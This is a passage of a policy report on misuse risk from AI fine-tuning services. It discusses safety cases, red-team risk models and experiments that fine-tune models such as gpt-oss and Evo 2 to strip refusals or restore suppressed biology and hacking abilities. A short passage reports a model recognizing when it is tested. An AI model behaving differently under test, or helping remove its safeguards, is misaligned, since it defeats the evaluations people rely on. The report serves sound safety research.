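- The provider removed four paragraphs about training data. They contained no result above a threshold.
- The evaluators received no payment and hold no shares in the provider.

None of this would help an attacker much. A legislator could ask why the provider refused to show its earlier tests, and a customer would know to expect tighter rules on cyber work. Both would still have to trust the evaluators' judgment that six variants were a serious attempt. A government institute could reduce the need for that trust by giving a second team the same access and comparing their findings.

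## The case for a published argument about remaining misuse risk

Suppose the second team agrees with the first that one of the six variants crossed the provider's cyber threshold. The provider still has to decide whether to keep selling fine-tuning, and that depends on more than the score. The service may be safe enough if its only customers are 20 hospitals it has vetted and it can cut any of them off within an hour, but it probably isn't if anyone with a credit card can sign up. A low score wouldn't be enough to decide either, because someone would still have to explain why customers couldn't fine-tune a more dangerous model than the evaluators did.

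Some researchers therefore want developers to set out their whole chain of reasoning, from what a model can do, through its safeguards, to how much harm people are likely to cause with it. A fine-tuning provider could publish that reasoning as an assurance argument, with test scores as part of the evidence. Readers could then see what the provider concluded from the scores and why.

### Where the idea comes from

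Engineers call such an argument a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and the car industry, health care and high-rise construction have since adopted them.

By the standard definition, a safety case shows only that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a good safety case for GPT-4.1 as OpenAI serves it to the public doesn't cover the same model once customers can fine-tune it.

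A safety case also needs to state the argument that links its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize one AI template for putting evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. If the evidence were a score of 52 on a hacking test, the developer would still have to explain why a model with that score can't help with a new kind of attack. Critics could then dispute the explanation as well as the score.

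Their larger complaint is that developers of AI safety cases start too late, with a finished model. An airliner is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and test flights confirm only part of that safety. A provider that plans to sell fine-tuning could, for example, decide early to leave dangerous material out of the original training, so that a customer who removes the model's refusals can get less dangerous information from it. It is still unclear how well this works, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses.

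*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It doesn't extend this to downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model. On that view, our chemical supplier doesn't have to write a safety case for its email assistant, but a provider of an advanced model should be able to justify letting customers fine-tune it.

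### Unable to cause harm, or kept from causing it

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms that a safety case against misuse can take. In an inability case, the developer uses dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model is capable and argues that its safeguards will hold, using evidence from a red team, a group whose job is to defeat those safeguards.

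It is simpler to argue that a model can't meaningfully help with misuse than that vetting and monitoring customers will prevent it, and the first argument is also harder to refute. If nobody can fine-tune GPT-4.1 to be of real use to a poisoner, it hardly matters who the customers are or how closely anyone monitors them. But the argument then has to cover the fine-tuned variants as well as the base model.

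Developers can no longer use this form of argument for the strongest models in some fields. In the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry.

Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that safeguards will stop everyone just because the developer's own people can't misuse the model, since a real attacker may try much harder. They would compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version to attack. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

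Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red teams can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### From a red team's hours to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to make that connection in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose assistant, without safeguards, would be a real help to an attacker. The developer wants to defend the claim that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year, measured in deaths or dollars.

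The attackers considered here are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer also has to argue, on the advice of experts, that helping with such attempts is the only important way the assistant could increase the risk.

Experts then write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask, and members of the red team try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each member takes and how many requests they get answered, and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). These data give a curve for each member relating hours spent to requests answered.

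Account bans would disrupt this measurement, so the developer tests their effect separately. During the main exercise, the developer tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds time to their totals. A different team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts.

The testers need to be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. They get the same resources or better and earn bonuses for beating the safeguards. They hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer a result that lets the product ship.

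#### Turning effort into risk

A safeguard that costs an attacker three weeks is valuable if most attackers give up after two, and nearly worthless if they will persist for a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine the red team's results with expert estimates of attackers' patience. Their formula for the annual risk is:

**risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk with no assistant, and calls the difference the uplift.

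Safeguards affect *p(t)* by making everything take longer. In this invented example, they triple the time an attacker needs:

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts, out of 100 | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 25 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| One year | 5 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
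| **Expected successes** | | **0.1** | **2.2** | **0.5** |

With safeguards, an attacker gets only as far in three months as he would in one month without them, so his chance of success falls from 4% to 1%. The assistant adds 2.1 successes per 100 attempts without safeguards and 0.4 with them. If there are ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million in damage, the safeguards reduce the assistant's contribution to expected damage from $21 million a year to $4 million.

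Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false. They assume, for example, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They argue that a developer can choose its figures cautiously enough to make up for such errors.

#### Keeping the estimate current

The red team's findings go out of date as thousands of users look for weaknesses and post what they find. In the example, the developer's policy is to release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, and to keep the red team working after release with access to the tricks circulating online. If the estimate is heading toward the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

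The one-month response time is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, but their reasoning is useful. They simulated a worst case in which someone suddenly discovers a way past every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to finish what they had started, so a developer that reacted within one month would be early enough. One month would be far too late for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and they leave that problem open.

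### What fine-tuning does to the example

Clymer and colleagues wrote about an assistant that users can talk to but can't retrain. Once customers can fine-tune it, several parts of their argument need replacing.

One claim in the argument is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use. Part of the evidence is that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. But a fine-tuning customer can train away the refusals, which leaves only the monitors and account bans.

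The simulated worst case also assumes that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like the unprotected version the developer has already tested. A fine-tuned variant could be more dangerous if the training added skill. In the table above, a customer who trained away the refusals would move the results partway from the last column toward the one before it. If the customer also taught the model something dangerous, the results could go beyond any column shown.

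The provider could remedy this by giving its red team the same tools as its customers. The team would try to get its own training data past the provider's screen, then use the resulting variant to attack the monitors. The provider would also need a new column for the most dangerous variant it could make itself, like the one OpenAI made from gpt-oss through malicious fine-tuning. An assurance argument for a fine-tuning service therefore needs capability tests of fine-tuned models, although it may not require the provider to publish every score.

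### An argument for a hosted service

The provider's main claim might be that letting approved customers fine-tune Model A adds no more than $50 million a year in expected damage from misuse. The figure is invented, and so is the argument below, which adapts the 2025 example to a hosted service.

| Supporting claim | Evidence the provider would need | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers:** Few people with harmful aims get an account, and those it bans rarely return. | Testers try to register under false identities and to come back after a ban. | Customers resell access to people the provider never checked. |
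| **Data screening:** The screen stops most training sets that would make the model dangerous. | The red team submits its own training sets. The provider counts how many get through and how many honest ones it rejects. | The provider adds a new training method or raises the limit on data. |
| **Variant testing:** No variant that passes the screen is likely to exceed a stated level of capability. | Specialists train variants to be as dangerous as they can, and the provider adds a margin for methods they didn't try. | Someone outside gets a better result from the same base model. |
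| **Monitoring:** The provider notices harmful use of a variant early. | Testers pursue a harmless stand-in for an attack over several weeks, and the provider records when its monitors raise an alarm. | A large customer switches to a service that keeps no records. |
| **Response:** Staff shut down a dangerous variant before its user can finish. | The provider runs unannounced drills, including at weekends, and records how long they take. | Staff cuts leave nobody to read the alerts. |

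In this argument, the provider makes a case for its service as a whole. It doesn't name the chemical supplier, whose variant counts only as one of thousands that passed the screen. If the supplier wanted to train on a database of toxic compounds, the provider could test that variant individually or ask for more proof of who would use it.

The variant-testing claim needs a margin, partly because the few variants tested may not represent the rest. The provider should publish that margin along with its capability limit.

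Most published arguments would probably cover the right-hand column too briefly. Without that column, a provider could write the argument once and keep citing it after the service had changed. Feakins and colleagues insist that engineers must keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. A fine-tuning provider would have to revise its argument whenever it offered a new base model, even if it changed nothing else.

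#### Why the safeguards can't all work one item at a time

The easiest way to screen training data and monitor use is to check each example and each request individually. Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that defenses that look for individual harmful samples are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent misuse of fine-tuning.

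A provider can multiply the miss rates of its data screen and its usage monitor only if their failures are unrelated. If each misses 10% of attackers, multiplying gives 1% who get past both. But when both checks have the same weakness, an attacker who gets past one may well get past the other, and the true figure could be close to 10%. The provider would have to measure the two together.

A provider's argument about remaining misuse risk would also need to include safeguards that work differently from a filter on individual examples, such as identity checks, tests of the finished variant and monitors that look for patterns across requests. The argument would be weak if its only evidence were such a filter, even a very accurate one.

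### A worked estimate

A simpler version of the calculation is easier to publish and to argue about. It has four inputs:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × share not stopped × chance that the variant makes the difference × harm per successful attack**

A variant "makes the difference" when the attacker succeeds with it and would have failed without it. An attack that would have worked just as well with a free model doesn't count, so the estimate already accounts for marginal risk.

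With invented numbers, a provider might expect 20 attempts a year to misuse its fine-tuning service. Its safeguards stop 90% of them, so two get through. In each of those two cases there is a 1% chance that the variant makes the difference, and a successful attack would do $1 billion in damage:

**20 × 10% × 1% × $1 billion = $20 million a year**

That is below the provider's limit of $50 million. It corresponds to one successful attack every 50 years on average, so the actual damage would be zero in nearly every year.

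If the chance that the variant makes the difference is 10% instead of 1%, the result is $200 million, four times the limit. But the inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold increase in any of them would have the same effect. The provider has to work out which input could plausibly be wrong by that much, because the conclusion depends most on that one.

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range (invented) | Expected harm per year across that range |
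|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 10–40 | $10–40 million |
| Share not stopped | 10% | 5–20% | $10–40 million |
| Chance that the variant makes the difference | 1% | 0.1–10% | $2–200 million |
| Harm per successful attack | $1 billion | $0.5–2 billion | $10–40 million |

In this example, only the third input can take the result over the limit by itself. The provider can use a red team to measure the share not stopped. It has much less evidence about the chance that a variant turns a failed attack into a successful one, which depends on how much capability fine-tuning adds and how much of that an attacker could have got elsewhere. More research on that question would improve the estimate more than another round of tests on the data screen.

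Smaller errors can also add up. If the other three inputs are all at the top of their ranges, the expected harm is $160 million, even though none is off by more than a factor of two.

The third input also has to apply to the attackers who get through, who may be unlike the rest. Suppose two of the 20 are skilled. They always get past the safeguards, and the variant has a 10% chance of making the difference for each of them. The provider always stops the other 18, who are so unskilled that the variant would make no difference for them. Averaged over all 20 attackers, the share not stopped is 10% and the chance is 1%, which gives the reassuring $20 million. But the expected harm from the two skilled attackers alone is 2 × 10% × $1 billion, or $200 million. Safeguards that catch mostly unskilled attackers can have a high success rate and reduce the risk very little.

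### When the weights are public

The provider can't make this kind of argument for an open-weight model, because four of the five supporting claims describe controls it no longer has. In the estimate above, the share not stopped would be close to 100%.

The remaining argument is inability, and it has to account for everything other people might later do to the model. It must stay true as training methods and data improve, so it needs a wider margin at release. OpenAI mainly used this argument to justify releasing gpt-oss, and supported it with a comparison to other open models.

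A developer could also argue that society will be able to cope with misuse. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their example but explain how it would fit their model. If software companies use AI to find and fix weaknesses quickly, an attack is less likely to succeed, or does less damage if it succeeds, so the risk falls even if the attacker isn't slowed down. The developer would need evidence from hospitals, power companies and software firms, over which it has little control.

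### Guesses, incentives and missing data

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. Experts estimate several of the most important inputs, and nobody can check whether an expert who chose 1% should have chosen 3%.

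They reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A provider that opens a fine-tuning service has already judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it has written down any numbers. Publishing the numbers lets critics point out which ones look wrong. This is a good reply as long as the provider publishes ranges. A single figure of $20 million would suggest false precision, while a range of $2 million to $200 million would show that the provider doesn't know whether it has met its own limit.

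Cautious estimates can help only up to a point. If the provider assumes the worst value for every input, almost any service will fail. Clymer and colleagues worry that such evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. After a few false alarms, managers may start to ignore the warnings.

Another objection is that the people who write the argument want it approved. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Those leaders also have products to launch. The safety case can then become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

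The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticized safety cases for their bad effects on how people reason, and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues, who argued for reporting results with and without safeguards, raised a related worry that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues, who report both criticisms, think Bowen and colleagues misread how engineers use safety cases, because engineers keep working on them until the system is retired. They think Greenblatt has identified a real weakness in safety cases for AI. Both responses are fair, but they describe safety cases done well, which a company in a hurry may not manage.

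*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the most pessimistic version of this objection. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, Westover considers a system in which companies may deploy a model only if outside auditors accept their safety case. He believes nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so he thinks the auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under great pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

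He criticizes using safety cases to decide how fast the whole industry should advance, and some of his reasons don't apply to fine-tuning. A provider would lose only modest revenue by refusing to let customers fine-tune its strongest model, so the pressure to approve should be lower. His point about theft does apply, because a safety case about what customers might do leaves out thieves, who could also steal the dangerous variants the provider built as tests.

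Publishing the argument offers some protection against biased authors, because outsiders can challenge its weakest claim immediately, whereas they would have to rerun a test to dispute its score. Reviewers with inside access can go further. In the assessment that thezvi describes, Apollo Research will examine four specific claims about OpenAI's models. A reviewer could report on each of the five supporting claims for a fine-tuning service in the same way.

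Such reviews also have to question claims that were reasonable when first made. The 2025 example includes the claim that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Part of the support for this was that models didn't appear able to fake good behavior reliably. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. A provider making the same claim today would need new evidence, although a model can recognize a test without cheating on it.

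The hardest objection to answer is that successful attacks may be too rare to test the provider's estimate. In the worked estimate, the provider expects one in 50 years. If that is right, the chance of a year without one is 98%. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 82%, so a quiet first year is almost no evidence that the estimate was correct. Five quiet years would still be weak evidence, since the chances are 90% and 37%, and by then the provider would have replaced the model several times.

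The provider can collect data on more frequent events, such as how many banned users return, how long alarms take to reach a human, and how many suspicious training sets turn up each month. If those figures are much worse than the argument assumed, they undermine it long before anyone is hurt. If they match, they support several of its inputs, but the chance that a variant makes the difference remains an expert judgment.

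### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI began to adopt the idea publicly in the autumn of 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

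The guidelines aim to keep OpenAI's own models under control during training. They recommend reviewing training data by hand, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises a priority alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. A customer's reinforcement fine-tuning job uses the same general technique, but a job on o4-mini is far from a frontier training run.

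In its November account of safety reviews and safety cases, OpenAI said it checks at each stage, from research to outside release, whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access people have to it. Permission to fine-tune is a kind of access, so a safety case for external release could include it. But OpenAI doesn't list customers' training as one of the stages, and it has not published a safety case for its fine-tuning service. Because the service is closing, OpenAI has little reason to write one now unless it plans to offer fine-tuning again on a stronger model.

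## How much dangerous capability does fine-tuning add?

A safety case for a fine-tuning service would need an estimate of how much more dangerous customers could make the model. Fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a model's refusals and often brings out knowledge the model already had. The evidence that it adds new dangerous skills is much weaker. In the best-documented attempt, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, and the gain in hacking was too small to distinguish from noise. But that attempt used a 2025 model that OpenAI judged below its High threshold.

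### Removing refusals

OpenAI tested malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model's weights, and published the results on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues ran the experiment to correct a flaw in earlier safety reports on open-weight models. Those reports measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

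The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it still answered general science questions about as well as before. Bowen and colleagues found similar results with helpful-only versions of Llama 3.

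Refusals can greatly distort a capability score. On a biology test that asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the maliciously fine-tuned version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. The gap between the two versions overstates how much knowledge fine-tuning added. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the versions without refusals seemed able to handle every stage, so the model already had much of the knowledge before the malicious fine-tuning.

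In hacking, removing refusals made no difference, because the released model had never refused a question in OpenAI's cyber tests.

### Training gpt-oss for biology and hacking

The researchers then trained one version of the model for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out the third risk that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold for that risk and they didn't expect fine-tuning to change that.

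#### Biology

The biology version was trained on specialist material and learned to use a web browser more effectively. The main comparison was with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold.

| What the test measures | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
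| Obscure practical knowledge, in multiple-choice form | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower | Lower |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower | Lower |

A "strong expert" here means someone who scored better than about 80% of the experts tested. The one-point lead over o3 is best treated as a tie. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. When OpenAI tested the release version, o3 scored higher on that test too.

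The model was therefore better at recalling facts than at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues noticed this weakness early and trained the model to correct it, but it still fell short of the experts. This is some evidence that fine-tuning can't easily add a skill, even when the trainers know exactly which one is missing.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with the best of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) on the first two tests, slightly ahead on published procedures and clearly ahead on unpublished ones. But the original gpt-oss also led the three models on unpublished procedures, so fine-tuning doesn't account for all of that lead.

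This comparison favored gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune its rivals. An attacker could also fine-tune Kimi K2, which might close much of the gap. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little marginal risk is therefore fairly safe. The comparison is less useful for estimating how dangerous any of these models could become, since three of the four didn't receive the same fine-tuning.

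SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer tasks, and judged that it was less reliable and showed less depth than o3 overall.

#### Hacking

The cyber version was trained on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and finds a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges, it scored three percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

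OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks. No model completed any of these scenarios without help, though Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could complete all five.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking. Browsing turned up something useful in only about 4% of attempts, and in most attempts the model never tried it. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more practice at hacking made little difference, since gpt-oss had already had extensive general training.

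Training the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 didn't help. This is mildly reassuring, since customers can also train on a stronger model's answers, but it was only one attempt in one field.

An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone searching a downloaded program for weaknesses, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

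#### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff who review such results, concluded that even the fine-tuned versions were below High in both fields. The original paper reported that the results contributed to the decision to release the weights. The version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's limits. Their training sets were fairly small and their software tools were simple. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, although many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Further training on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out might have added more capability. OpenAI has better training tools and more expertise than most attackers, so its failure suggests that most attackers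 would fail too. But a government weapons program could have specialists and data that OpenAI lacked.

### METR's review

A score below o3's is less reassuring the closer o3 was to the threshold. In its October 2025 review of the experiment, METR described o3 as "close to OpenAI's High threshold". OpenAI had found that o3 scored above the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, all except the test of published laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought this test might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

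METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of some tests. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model. OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

OpenAI has tested malicious fine-tuning on at least one model that its customers could also fine-tune, o4-mini. The full results would be directly relevant to hosted fine-tuning, but the published paper contains only a brief comparison between gpt-oss and a version of o4-mini trained not to refuse.

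METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent:

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of the test on published procedures | Replaced a version that had overestimated performance and retested every model |
| Train the model on material closer to that test | Added training in finding laboratory errors |
| Show whether more computing time per question raises scores | Published a chart for one evaluation |
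| State what resources the imagined attacker has | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Explain what would make a model High | Published no clear criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. In its table, METR credited OpenAI with adopting eight of the 17 recommendations, while OpenAI counted nine. OpenAI adopted most of the advice on drawing out the model's capabilities but only two of METR's six proposals for additional tests.

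The missing criteria are the most serious gap. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning limits set before seeing the results. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore judge that OpenAI seriously tried to bring out the model's abilities, but they can't check its conclusion that the model stayed below High.

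METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed each urgent point. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should have released the weights. It also had no mandate to consider retraining by someone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model and do much less work.

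### Recovering abilities a model was trained to hide

The gpt-oss experiment mixed several kinds of training, so it can't show precisely how much of the biology gain came from better use of knowledge the model already had. Researchers can isolate that effect by deliberately suppressing an ability and then trying to restore it.

Fine-tuning usually restores suppressed abilities easily. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues, and others in which a small amount of fine-tuning was particularly effective at bringing out latent abilities. The best available methods for suppressing abilities durably could withstand only dozens or hundreds of training examples.

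O'Brien and colleagues saw the same weakness when they tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material while leaving other topics alone. At first the model did poorly on questions about hazardous biology, as intended. But the protection quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on text that had nothing to do with biology.

The model can't have learned the biology from that text, so the knowledge must have survived the circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. Further fine-tuning can remove this wrapper.

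A provider that relies on suppressing dangerous knowledge therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on harmless data will produce a harmless model. The chemical supplier in our example could restore that knowledge by fine-tuning on delivery schedules.

How quickly an ability appears during fine-tuning helps testers judge whether the model already had it. If it appears after a few dozen examples, the model almost certainly had most of it already, because so few examples can't teach a whole subject. If it appears only after long training on specialist material, the model may be learning something new. A low score after a serious attempt at fine-tuning is much better evidence that the ability is missing than a low score on the released model.

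### Teaching a model what it never learned

To test whether fine-tuning can supply missing knowledge, researchers need a model that never had it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on similar general text, but filtered documents related to biological threats out of some of the training sets. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on hazardous biology.

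The researchers measured that knowledge with fairly harmless multiple-choice questions about topics relevant to biological weapons. They had to discard many of the questions because models could guess the answers. On the original four-option test, always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If fine-tuning taught a model such tricks, its higher score could be mistaken for knowledge of biology.

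The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards of other kinds had withstood. Training on unrelated text, which had undone the circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

This is the best evidence that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model a subject it has never seen. But the models were small and not competitive even with others of their size. A larger model might learn faster because it can build on more related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also note that 300 million tokens isn't very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to do that could probably train for longer.

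They think good training material may be harder to get than computing time. The collection they used is only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but it and its test questions cost their makers more than $200,000. Truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble, although a state laboratory might already have it.

However, an attacker may not need to teach the model anything, because the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. A model with a search tool could find some of the missing information itself. But a person who has the right document can also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small.

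OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering does much less. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous text out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of certain biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues conclude that if halving the data had little effect on performance, an attacker who added more of it might not gain much either.

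#### Models of DNA

Some biological AI models process and generate genetic sequences instead of English. Evo 2, an open-weight model of this kind, is a useful test of how much capability fine-tuning can add because its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the viruses missing from its original training data and held others back for testing. After less than an hour of computing on one high-end chip, the model predicted the sequences of a held-out species closely related to the fine-tuning examples as well as it predicted the harmless DNA from its original training.

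Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions for close relatives of the viruses it had seen, but not reliably for more distant ones. In one virus family, prediction error on an unseen genus, the level above species, fell by about 20% but remained above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, much longer training produced no significant improvement.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect a virus. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The fine-tuned result was close to that of a protein model trained without such filtering.

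Fine-tuning raised the correlation almost fivefold, to 0.164, but from a tiny base. By a rough conversion, the fine-tuned model would put two mutations in the right order about 55% of the time, up from 51%. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and write that their findings don't directly indicate a real-world threat.

Much of that ability may not have been new either. The researchers also trained a simple statistical tool on Evo 2's internal activity, without fine-tuning the model, and the tool reached a correlation of up to 0.159 on nearly the same set of mutations. Evo 2 had apparently learned relevant patterns from other organisms' DNA, which filtering by type of virus couldn't remove.

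*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) also used fine-tuning to test how robust this kind of filtering is. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, cites both studies in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them. If the missing data are public, anyone with the weights can retrain the model on them. GovAI lists help with this retraining among the ways general chatbots could increase biological risk.

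These results don't transfer directly to a chatbot, because Evo 2 processes genetic sequences and can't explain a laboratory method to a novice. But they do show that how much capability fine-tuning adds can depend on the task, even within one model. Fine-tuning added a lot for close relatives and little for distant ones, and careful measurement could already find almost all of the added capability inside the model before fine-tuning.

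### Why a higher score need not mean more harm

A real gain in capability may not help an attacker who is limited by something else. A novice trying to make a virus needs correct instructions, but also steady hands, working equipment and the judgment to notice when cells are dying.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless laboratory virus.

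The researchers had expected AI to help a great deal. The first three rows of this table give rates for completing the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers' planning assumption** | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| **Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters** | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| **Actual result** | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| **Growing cells successfully** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

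Neither difference in the actual results was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

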